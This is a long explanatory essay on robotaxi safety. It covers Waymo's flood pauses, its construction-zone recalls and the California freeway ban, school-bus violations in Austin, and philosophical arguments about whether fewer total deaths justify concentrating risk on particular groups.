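In the invented example from earlier, the death rate on miles covered by water could be nearly 400 per 100 million, or about 4 in a million for each mile. Suppose an emergency stop in a traffic lane kills somebody one time in a million. Stopping in front of water is then about four times safer than driving a mile through it. But if the car knows only that the road is flood-prone, the death rate is 20 per 100 million miles, and driving on for a mile is five times safer than stopping. A map of flood-prone roads is therefore useful for planning routes,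 but being on one of those roads is a poor reason for an emergency stop.

### Limits that a car crosses mid-trip

Storms are difficult because conditions can change after a passenger has got in. If rides last up to 40 minutes and a car needs another 20 to get back to its depot, the last ride has to begin at least an hour before the water arrives. A company that keeps offering rides until its cars detect flooding will stop too late for the cars already on the road.

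Waymo paused service again five days after the first pause, this time acting earlier. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the company agreed to stop its San Francisco service before heavy rain and king tides (exceptionally high tides). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) describes the pause as covering the Bay Area.

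A pause across a whole region also takes cars off streets that would have stayed dry. With the invented death rates, pausing every car and leaving the trips to human drivers would save lives if more than about 1 in 500 of the miles would have been through flood water. This assumes that human drivers still cause only 1 death per 100 million miles, but they surely do worse in a storm, so the real threshold would be higher. Even so, a broad pause for a day or two looks reasonable when the operator can't predict which streets will flood.

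### The construction-zone recalls

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and the following spring its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. The dates up to June in the table below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on July 2.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
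| After April 20 | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars respond to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| May 19 | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo decides on a recall, covering 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16–29 | Waymo updates the software |
| June 25 | Freeway driving begins to resume |
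| October 1 – November 9 | Cars enter closed lanes in eleven more incidents |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files another recall |

Waymo attributed the spring incidents to its software, which sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble began near where the lanes merged.

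Excluding construction from the ODD would not by itself have fixed either cause. A car can't detect that it is leaving its ODD if it doesn't recognise the construction zone. If it recognises the zone but swerves into it to avoid something else, its priorities need to change. The software update in June therefore improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also took steps to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one.

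### Whether the November recall concerns the same fault

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19 and announced them the next day. One plainly concerns a different problem. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software on November 6.

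The other recall, number 26E086, concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on November 30 that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. Waymo counted eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. It was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy.

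The dangerous behaviour is the same as in June. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also linked it to earlier cases, saying that three cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5 and that "similar incidents" had occurred on May 18, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On November 6, another Waymo tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. That looks like a somewhat different failure, although it also involved a lane the car should not have used.

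It is less clear whether the same software error was responsible. Waymo attributed the November recall to "unusual circumstances", which could mean a flaw that the June update left in place, a new flaw, or a layout of cones that the engineers had not considered. The November recall also includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. Whatever the cause, the June remedy did not reliably keep the cars out of coned-off areas where construction workers may be working.

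### Why the repair looked successful for a while

Waymo listed no incidents between June 25, when it returned to freeways, and October 1. This was weaker evidence that the repair had worked than it might seem.

The 13 incidents in the June report happened on only three dates, with seven on one day. Cars running the same software are likely to misinterpret the same cones in the same way, so the 13 incidents may amount to only three independent failures. Freeway service had been running for about six months, so there was about one bad day every two months. At that rate, an unrepaired system would have about a 20% chance of getting through the 98 days without another. This estimate is rough, and the June report also mentions other, undated events. If those were similar, a summer without incidents would have been less likely by chance.

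There were 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. To tell whether the update helped, we would also need the number of freeway miles the cars drove in each period or, better, the number of construction zones they passed.

The spring incidents also show that a narrow repair can leave similar failures unfixed. After the incidents in Phoenix, Waymo improved how its cars responded to freeway closures. A month later, cars in the Bay Area entered closed lanes in a different way, between cones in the next lane. The simulated humanoid had the same weakness, since it still fell from unfamiliar poses.

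### An ODD that is too wide

A company can also define its ODD so broadly that it includes the dangerous conditions. If its engineers had designed the invented system for "all public roads", the system would never leave its ODD, even on a flooded road.

Combinations of conditions are especially easy to miss. An operational design domain with five road types, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and three levels of traffic has 15 individual conditions to test, but 180 combinations. Waymo's flood defect occurred when there was standing water on roads with higher speed limits. Tests of faster roads in dry weather would not have revealed it, and tests of flooding on slow streets might not have either.

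ISO's format lets a developer exclude a combination of two conditions while still allowing each one separately. Waymo's interim flood remedy did roughly this by targeting the times and places where faster roads were likely to flood. But a developer has to discover a dangerous combination before excluding it, and Waymo discovered this one when a car drove into the water.

Freeways raise a related problem because construction is too common there to treat as an exception. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026) calls it a daily feature of American freeways and argues that a service that couldn't reliably detect cones and closure signs wasn't ready for freeways. That seems right for unplanned closures, which no map can show in advance. But the Phoenix closures were planned, so a company with good information from road agencies could have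 routed its cars around them.

### An ODD that is too narrow

Narrow limits make a system safer, but they also make its safety record less informative. ASAM, an association that develops automotive standards, says the situations a vehicle may face depend on its operational design domain (ODD). A shuttle on a fixed urban route may encounter pedestrians and cyclists, while a car limited to dry, divided motorways rarely will, so a clean record for one is almost no evidence that the other is safe.

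Easy conditions also make it harder to show that a system is safer than human drivers. Suppose a company keeps its taxis on slow streets in daylight, where human drivers cause only 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the taxis have a lower rate, the company would need them to drive 3 billion miles without a death, ten times as many as on roads where the human rate is 1 per 100 million miles.

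Pausing service can also bias a comparison with human drivers. If a robotaxi service shuts down in every storm while the human benchmark includes stormy days, the service avoids some of the most difficult driving. The effect is probably small in most cities. If human drivers did 2% of their miles in storms and crashed three times as often per mile in them, storms would raise their average crash rate by only 4%, far too little to explain the 82% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports.

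The freeway limits matter more for interpreting Waymo's record. Its published comparison covers only surface streets, and the incidents in the closed lanes caused no collisions, so the headline figure would not have shown the risk to construction workers. Judging that risk fairly would also require knowing how often human drivers enter closed lanes.

### What exclusion costs

If robotaxis are kept off a road, some passengers will switch to human drivers, who have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco by every available estimate. Waymo's benchmark implies about six more injury crashes for every million miles that moved from Waymo to human drivers there, and the lower benchmark in the IIHS study implies about 0.6. Passengers who took a train or stayed at home instead would not add to these crashes.

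The freeway ban has a different effect, because Waymo's cars can still make many of the same trips on surface streets. Human drivers have more fatal crashes per mile on surface streets than on freeways. Nobody knows yet whether Waymo's cars follow the same pattern. If they do, the ban would protect construction workers but move some risk to passengers, pedestrians and cyclists.

Restricting where a system runs can also make trips slower and less convenient. *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (Focal News, 2026) notes that the ban blocks freeway routes to the airport. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas. Most areas therefore lost no service, but the five included the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County and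 Phoenix, which account for most of the miles in Waymo's safety data.

Permanent exclusions would raise a question of fairness. If a company never serves a district that floods, the residents get none of the gain in safety. They may even end up worse off than before robotaxis existed if robotaxis elsewhere put ordinary taxi companies out of business. The company also collects no driving data in an excluded district, which makes it harder to show later that the exclusion is unnecessary.

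### Choosing between exclusion and repair

Exclusion is faster than repair. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the flood, whereas the freeway software update began four weeks after the Bay Area incidents. A company can also verify an exclusion more easily, by checking its logs to confirm that no car used the road. Verifying a repair requires showing that the cars behave correctly in situations they rarely encounter.

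How quickly limits are tightened depends on the operator's willingness to act, however. The autumn incidents had begun by early October, but Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes on November 9. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the DMV modified the company's permit two days later. Waymo then extended the pause to its other markets. By then the DMV had concluded that earlier corrective actions and restrictions had not stopped the incursions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

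Repair is still the better long-term answer for hazards that a car can meet without warning, such as burst water mains or police officers in the road, because only closing the service would keep every car away from them. Waymo handled the intersection fault with a software update alone, which makes sense because a company can't predict where an officer will start directing traffic. Excluding a planned freeway closure or a road that floods every winter restricts the service so little that a company can keep the exclusion as a second safeguard, even after repairing the software.

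The DMV will lift its restriction when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. To test the repair, Waymo could rebuild the 24 reported incidents on a closed track, vary the cones, signs and surrounding traffic, and withhold some of the layouts from the engineers until the repair is finished. Another summer with few or no incidents would be poor evidence that the repair works. After the tests, Waymo could return to one freeway at a time, starting at hours when no work is scheduled, so that fewer workers would be in danger if the repair were incomplete.

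## Risk moved onto particular people: robotaxis and school buses in Austin

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly endangered children on foot by driving past school buses that had stopped for them, even though the cars have far fewer injury crashes in the city than human drivers do. An operator can keep its cars off a flooded road, but it can't avoid school buses the same way, because they stop on ordinary streets all over a city.

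### Risk transfer and uneven benefit

A *risk transfer* is a change that lowers total harm but raises it for an identifiable group. Harm to the group has risen if it exceeds what the group would have suffered without the change, whatever the group's share of all victims. Suppose human drivers in some region would kill 100 people, including 2 children getting on or off a school bus.

| Invented example | All deaths | Children at school buses | Result |
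|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 2 | |
| System A | 50 | 50 | Risk transfer: 25 times the danger to these children |
| System B | 50 | 1.9 | Uneven benefit: the children gain, but only slightly |
| System C | 1 | 1 | Everyone gains, though the only victim is a child |

System A is based on a hypothetical from Koopman and Widen in which total deaths halve but every person harmed is a child at a school bus. They concede that this is probably too specific to happen, but argue that the public might reject such a system even though it saves lives. They think road workers, cyclists, people with disabilities and people with darker skin are among the groups that could lose out. Today's road users as a whole can also lose out if a company puts immature cars on the road so that later versions will be safer.

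Risk usually shifts onto particular people without anyone choosing them. In the "trolley problem", the choice is deliberate, because a car must hit somebody and its software selects whom. Koopman and Widen expect such dilemmas to make up a small fraction of crashes. They suggest that once the software predicts that the car will hurt someone, it may not switch to a manoeuvre that would hurt anyone who was not already in danger. A car about to hit a tree could not swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. In Austin, no engineer decided that children should bear more risk. Waymo says the problem began with a change to how its software predicts what other road users will do.

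### Criteria beyond total harm

Koopman and Widen argue that an automated vehicle is acceptably safe only if it meets six conditions together:

- It causes no more total harm than human drivers do in comparable conditions and comparable vehicles.
- It transfers as little risk as possible, and none onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
- It almost never drives in a way that would count as negligent in a person.
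- Its developer follows the industry's own safety standards.
- No single behaviour poses an unreasonable risk, however safe the vehicle is overall.
- Its developer deals with ethical concerns such as transparency and accountability, and doesn't use test drivers as scapegoats.

Another of their hypotheticals shows why negligence is listed separately from risk transfer. Pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. Pedestrians are much safer than before, so no risk has been transferred to them. But courts judge the particular act, so a person who has saved 1,000 lives is still guilty of a later homicide. American regulators also tend to address one behaviour at a time, because their main tool is a recall for a specific defect.

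The conditions can be hard to apply. "Almost never" doesn't specify a rate, and what a strict ban on risk transfer prohibits depends, like worst-group risk, on how finely someone divides the population. Children at a school bus are an easy case because the law already singles them out for protection.

### How the violations began

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated August 20, 2025 made this feature conflict with the law. A car that had stopped for a bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

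On September 22, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after seeing a media report of the incident (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had happened before.

Waymo decided on October 30 to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule. On November 5 it told the Austin Independent School District (ISD) in a letter that software updates were in place. In a reply dated November 20, Austin ISD (2025) listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo's letter. In one of them, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

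Those five violations are weaker evidence against the update than they seem, because Waymo installed it gradually and didn't finish until November 17, so some of the five cars may still have had the old software. The district's complaint was still fair, because the letter had reassured it before every car had the update.

### The request to stop at bus hours

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to.

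Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the Austin school district's police chief as saying that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating." The district told Reuters that there had been another violation on December 1, according to an article collected by the AI Incident Database. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on December 5 but maintained that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service.

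Koopman argues that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its operational design domain until its cars could handle them. The district publishes its bus stops and estimated times, and Koopman reports that it has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo could have routed its empty cars around active stops, treated every stopped school bus as loading, or put safety drivers in the cars during school bus hours. Any of these would have kept more of the service running and sent fewer passengers back to human drivers than the full pause for eight hours a day that the district wanted.

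### Violations after the recall

The recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. Its remedy was the software update that Waymo had already finished installing on November 17, so Koopman's two failed fixes, one in November and one in December, seem to be the same update. The later violations show that this update did not solve the whole problem.

The violations continued into the new year. On December 19, a Waymo drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). On January 14, a Waymo passed a bus on a route for children with special needs. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, though Blad gave the total as 23 two weeks later.

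By the higher count, there were five more violations in the roughly five school weeks after the district's November letter. The autumn rate would have produced seven or eight. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance, so this is little evidence of improvement.

The violations also probably didn't all come from a single fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it described, when the district had already counted 19 violations. Koopman points out that many of the videos show cars that didn't visibly stop or slow down, which doesn't fit an account of cars stopping and then setting off too soon. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that at least one came before the August software.

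Austin may not be unusually dangerous. Its school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, whereas Koopman notes that the Atlanta reports depend on somebody happening to see a robotaxi. The Los Angeles school district told Blad it had no documented violations, which could mean robotaxis commit fewer violations there or that nobody was recording them.

### The wrong answer on January 12

The best-documented violation took place at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

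An empty, oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles in the lane next to the Waymo then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went past, and the worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

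The other five presumably had human drivers, so the Waymo was behaving better than the traffic around it until the worker gave it a wrong answer. The School Bus Fleet headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, because the NTSB's account is preliminary and the agency has not named a probable cause. Investigators may want to know what the worker could see, how long they had to decide, and why one wrong answer was enough to make the car move.

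Waymo's recall had described a different failure. The November update changed the software so that it wouldn't put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped, but it couldn't correct a person who misread the signals. A more cautious design would keep the car stopped whenever its own cameras detect flashing red lights on a school bus, whatever the remote worker replies. A wrong "no" from the worker sends a car past children, while a wrong "yes" only causes a short delay.

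### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo says its cars hit nobody in these incidents. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that he was confident they were better at this than human drivers. Waymo also told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*) that its cars had gone ahead cautiously when no one was present. That can't be true of every case, because the district recorded a student still in the road.

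In reply to an Austin television station, Waymo cited its rate of crashes that injure pedestrians, which is one-twelfth of the human benchmark. That average could hide worse driving at bus stops.

Human drivers do set a low standard. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that they illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year in the United States. In Austin, the school district's police had issued more than 7,000 violation notices by the time Waymo had received 24.

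In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman makes a back-of-the-envelope comparison of violations per car. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or about 12 for every 100 cars. He estimates about 1 for every 100 cars for human drivers, and so describes Waymo's record as "perhaps 10x worse".

The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles imply that each robotaxi drives about 1,000 miles a week, while a typical American car drives a little over 200. Adjusting for this would shrink Koopman's gap to two or three times the human rate. Even that is uncertain, because robotaxis may meet more school buses per mile than other cars, since they stay on city streets, or fewer, since they work late into the night.

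Koopman also cites a police statement that about 98% of drivers who received a violation notice in the first semester didn't receive a second, which he takes as a sign that people learn from their tickets. But if only about 1% of cars get a notice in a semester, nearly all drivers would avoid a second one even if they had learned nothing. His argument that the violations undermine Waymo's claims of experience is stronger, because if the August release introduced the fault, the tens of millions of miles driven earlier on older software could not have revealed it.

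### What would settle the claim

The right measure is violations per encounter, the share of vehicles that pass a stopped bus out of all those that reach it with time to stop. The cameras on Austin's buses could supply this rate for human drivers and for Waymo's cars on the same streets at the same hours, if an analyst counted the vehicles that stopped as well as those that drove past. It would also help to separate one-lane from multi-lane roads and to record whether a child was outside the bus, since a slow pass beside an empty pavement is less dangerous than a fast one with a child in the road.

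It would not take long to find out whether Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do. If human drivers pass 1 in 100 of the stopped buses they reach, about 300 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that Waymo's cars do better. If the human rate is 1 in 1,000, it would take about 3,000. Waymo's cars have thousands of encounters a week, although an unknown share of them may involve buses that aren't loading.

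In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo should therefore have the data for its side of the comparison with human drivers, but it has not published them. Until it does, neither the claim that Waymo outperforms human drivers nor Koopman's claim that it is much worse is proven.

### A hazard without a victim

The Austin case is an example of a concentrated hazard, though none of the reported violations involved a collision or an injury to a child. It may also be a risk transfer, but the comparison with human drivers needed to tell is missing. If Waymo's cars pass stopped buses more often than human drivers do, and are no more careful as they go by, then children at bus stops were worse off even as the streets became safer for nearly everyone else.

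The lack of collisions is only weak evidence of safety. After 24 passes without a collision, the risk on each pass could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The true risk is surely far lower, since human drivers pass buses millions of times a year and almost never hit anyone. But that also means almost any driver would probably get through 24 violations without hurting a child, so Waymo's record can't show that its cars were especially careful.

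On January 23, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran into the street from behind a double-parked car near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She suffered minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. No school bus appears to have been involved, so the incident doesn't belong in the Austin count.

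### The investigations in late 2026

Both federal agencies were still investigating the school bus violations in November 2026. The NTSB had opened its inquiry in January, and Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a new one on November 6, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the new investigation will examine whether the 2025 remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

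NHTSA found that most of the incidents it counted occurred after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. That is a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that the update had no effect. Waymo dates the widespread fault to mid-September, two months before the installation was finished. If NHTSA kept counting into the autumn of 2026, its count included about eight months of school after the update. Half of all the incidents would then fall after the update even if it prevented three-quarters of the violations in an average month, and a growing fleet would raise that share. Outsiders can't work out the rate because the total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog report on the regulator's filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

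Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If that account is complete, it is the best evidence so far that the problem has shrunk in Austin, where school bus cameras would probably have caught further violations. At 1.5 violations a week, there would have been about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November. But a violation doesn't always lead to a citation, and the absence of citations would be much weaker evidence in a city without bus cameras.

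### Fire crews in the Tenderloin

The case in San Francisco is less clear-cut, but there the people at risk share a neighbourhood. The city's fire department has reported robotaxis getting in the way of its crews, and Koopman counts 11 of 74 such reports (15%) in the Tenderloin, a small, poor and crowded downtown district with less than 5% of the city's residents.

Exposure could explain much of this. A robotaxi can obstruct a fire crew only if the two meet, which happens more often in districts where robotaxis drive more and crews get more calls. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Tenderloin has 5% of the city's robotaxi miles and that a robotaxi there is three times as likely per mile to meet a crew as one elsewhere. The district would then account for about 14% of all encounters, close to its share of the reports, even if the cars behaved the same everywhere. There are only 74 reports,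 so the district's long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 25%.

To check, an analyst would need robotaxi mileage and emergency calls for each district over the same months. If exposure explains the Tenderloin's share, the cars behave no differently there than elsewhere, and they need to respond better to fire crews throughout the city. But Tenderloin residents would still wait for a blocked fire engine or ambulance more often than people in other districts.

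## Whether fewer deaths overall can justify more risk for a few

Sometimes an operator can't keep a system away from the people it endangers, as with the school buses in Austin. If the invented taxi service has to run everywhere or nowhere, allowing it would prevent about six deaths per billion miles but raise the expected deaths on flood-prone roads from 0.1 to 2.

### The argument for the average

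The case for accepting the system rests on three premises:

1. Each death counts equally, so an outcome is worse the more people die.
2. The system causes fewer deaths than human drivers do.
3. No available alternative causes fewer deaths than the system.

If all three are true, the operator should deploy the system.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) accepts much of this argument but not all of it. The commission makes a positive balance of risks a condition for licensing, and it doesn't regard technologically unavoidable risks as a reason to reject a system that meets this condition. But it also puts the protection of individuals ahead of "all other utilitarian considerations", and says only that introducing automated driving "may be" ethically required if it reduces harm. iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, drops this qualification in its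 summary and calls automated driving an ethical imperative if it causes fewer accidents. Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the commission's report helped lead to Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation make a stronger case for early deployment. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how they modelled American road deaths in 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer by 2035. These cars save 1.1 million lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 if regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. RAND reports that waiting for large safety gains did not lead to fewer long-term deaths under any of the conditions the researchers explored.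 Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, though RAND states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

### How anyone would know that deaths have fallen

To follow this advice, a regulator has to know whether a car is 10% safer, and Kalra acknowledges that there is no accepted way to find out before the cars are in wide use. At the invented human rate of 1 death per 100 million miles, a system that was truly 10% safer would have to drive about 60 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it was safer at all. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise concludes that automated vehicles have driven far too few miles to support strong claims about fatal crashes.

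Larger differences take fewer miles to prove. Proving that a system is 60% safer, like the invented one, would take about 1.3 billion miles. Waymo's cars probably prevent some deaths, but that is an inference from their record on injuries in milder crashes.

The second premise is also about total deaths, but companies usually report deaths per mile. If robotaxis are cheap and convenient, people may travel more. A system that is 10% safer per mile does not reduce total deaths if people travel about 11% further because of it. Travel would have to grow two and a half times to cancel the invented system's benefit.

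### Alternatives to deploying now

An operator that can't exclude the dangerous roads can still wait until engineers have repaired the system. Suppose the fleet would drive a billion miles a year, and engineers need a year to make the system as safe on flood-prone roads as it is elsewhere. Waiting prevents 1.9 deaths on those roads but leads to 7.9 more on the others. Deploying immediately and repairing the system later therefore results in fewer deaths overall, provided that deployment doesn't slow down the repair.

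Public anger could change this calculation. Kalra warns that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, even if the car was relatively safe. She thinks the right time to introduce the cars is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Koopman and Widen expect adverse reactions when deaths follow a pattern that the developer could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total harm has fallen. In the example, deploying a year early saves six lives, but a 25% chance of a three-year shutdown would cancel that gain, because the repaired system would have saved eight lives a year. People who care only about total deaths therefore also have a reason to avoid concentrated risk.

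The alternatives also include changes to the roads. The German commission wants developers and public authorities to use every technical option to prevent dangerous situations, including better sensors and "intelligent" road infrastructure. If linking the cars to a flood gauge would remove most of the danger, the third premise is false, even though neither human drivers nor the unmodified system could do better.

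### Whether deaths can be added up

Part of the first premise is that each person's death matters equally, which hardly anyone disputes. The more controversial part is that we can add deaths together, so that saving enough people justifies any amount of extra danger for a few.

Adding deaths together can have consequences that are hard to accept. If the invented system caused 80 deaths per 100 million miles on flood-prone roads instead of 20, the overall rate would be 9.98 deaths per billion miles, compared with 10 under human drivers. Judged by the average, the system would still be better, although it would save only one life in every 50 billion miles and make flood-prone roads 80 times as dangerous as before.

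The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected this kind of addition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his theory, contractualism, people should act on principles that no one could reasonably reject. As Suikkanen explains, Scanlon allows only individual complaints as objections, so a million people's minor complaints can't together outweigh one person's serious complaint. In Scanlon's best-known example, a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him immediately would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching.

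Road deaths are harder for contractualists because lives are at stake on both sides. Their answer depends on whether they judge people's complaints by what eventually happens to each person (*ex post*) or by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*).

If we judge complaints by outcomes, everyone who dies has an equally serious one. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break ties between equally serious complaints. Fewer people die under the system, so this version of contractualism would probably favour it.

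When complaints are based on people's prospects, the verdict depends on who uses the flood-prone roads. If all passengers use them equally, each becomes safer and nobody has a complaint. But if the only users are the 1% of passengers who live along those roads, the residents' yearly risk of death rises by 190 in 100,000, while everyone else's falls by 8 in 100,000. Each resident has a far stronger complaint than anybody else, so this version rules out the system.

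### Known and unknown victims

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends judging by prospects. Frick imagines a virus that threatens a million children, and three possible vaccines. The first saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The third fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whom doctors can identify from their genes.

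The second and third vaccines would each leave about 1,000 children dead. Frick allows doctors to choose the second over the first because it offers every child a better prospect, but not the third over the first, because 1,000 known children would die to spare the others a limp. The invented system resembles the second vaccine if everyone uses the flood-prone roads equally, and the third if only the residents use them.

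Other contractualists disagree with Frick. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that judging by prospects has consequences that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging by outcomes. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes problems with both versions. Judging by outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, because almost any large project kills somebody. Judging by prospects may lead contractualism to recommend the same thing as ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the road example, the two agree when everyone rides the same mix of roads, but not when the residents bear all the danger.

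If nobody can tell which roads will flood, every passenger's estimated risk is about 4 in 100,000, even though the residents' real risk is 200 in 100,000. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues that the strength of a complaint should depend on objective risk, not on uncertainty from lack of knowledge. On that view, the residents probably have a strong complaint even before anyone finds the dangerous roads. This seems right, because otherwise an operator could weaken people's complaints by choosing not to investigate.

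### Fair exchange, consent and compensation

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that people have a right not to have others put them at risk. He argues that this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving is an example, since each driver endangers others and accepts similar danger from them. In the invented service, passengers who do less than about 4% of their riding on flood-prone roads gain from the exchange because they are safer overall, but residents who ride only on those roads do not. Those residents might gain in other ways, such as cheaper rides, but counting more kinds of benefit makes Hansson's test less demanding.

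Consent could justify the risk to passengers if the operator told them which roads were dangerous. A resident who knew that the yearly risk was 1 in 500 could refuse to ride. But refusing would be hard if robotaxis had put other taxis out of business. Pedestrians never get to choose, and asking everyone on the street for permission wouldn't work, since a single refusal would stop the service.

Compensation is more promising, at least in theory. For every resident there are 99 other passengers, whose combined yearly risk falls by 792 in 100,000, about four times the resident's increase of 190. Suppose people value safety at $10 million per death prevented, a round figure somewhat below the one American regulators use. The resident's extra risk would then be worth $19,000 a year. The other passengers could cover this by contributing $192 each, and each would gain safety worth $800. However,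 money cannot help a resident who dies, and many people would want far more than $19,000 to accept a 1-in-500 chance of dying each year.

The operator could instead pay only the people who are harmed, or their families. Most people probably think victims deserve this. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, a theory that judges risks only by people's prospects beforehand can't explain why. If a risk was acceptable to someone beforehand, that person seems to have no complaint left when the accident happens.

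### A rule that protects every category of road user

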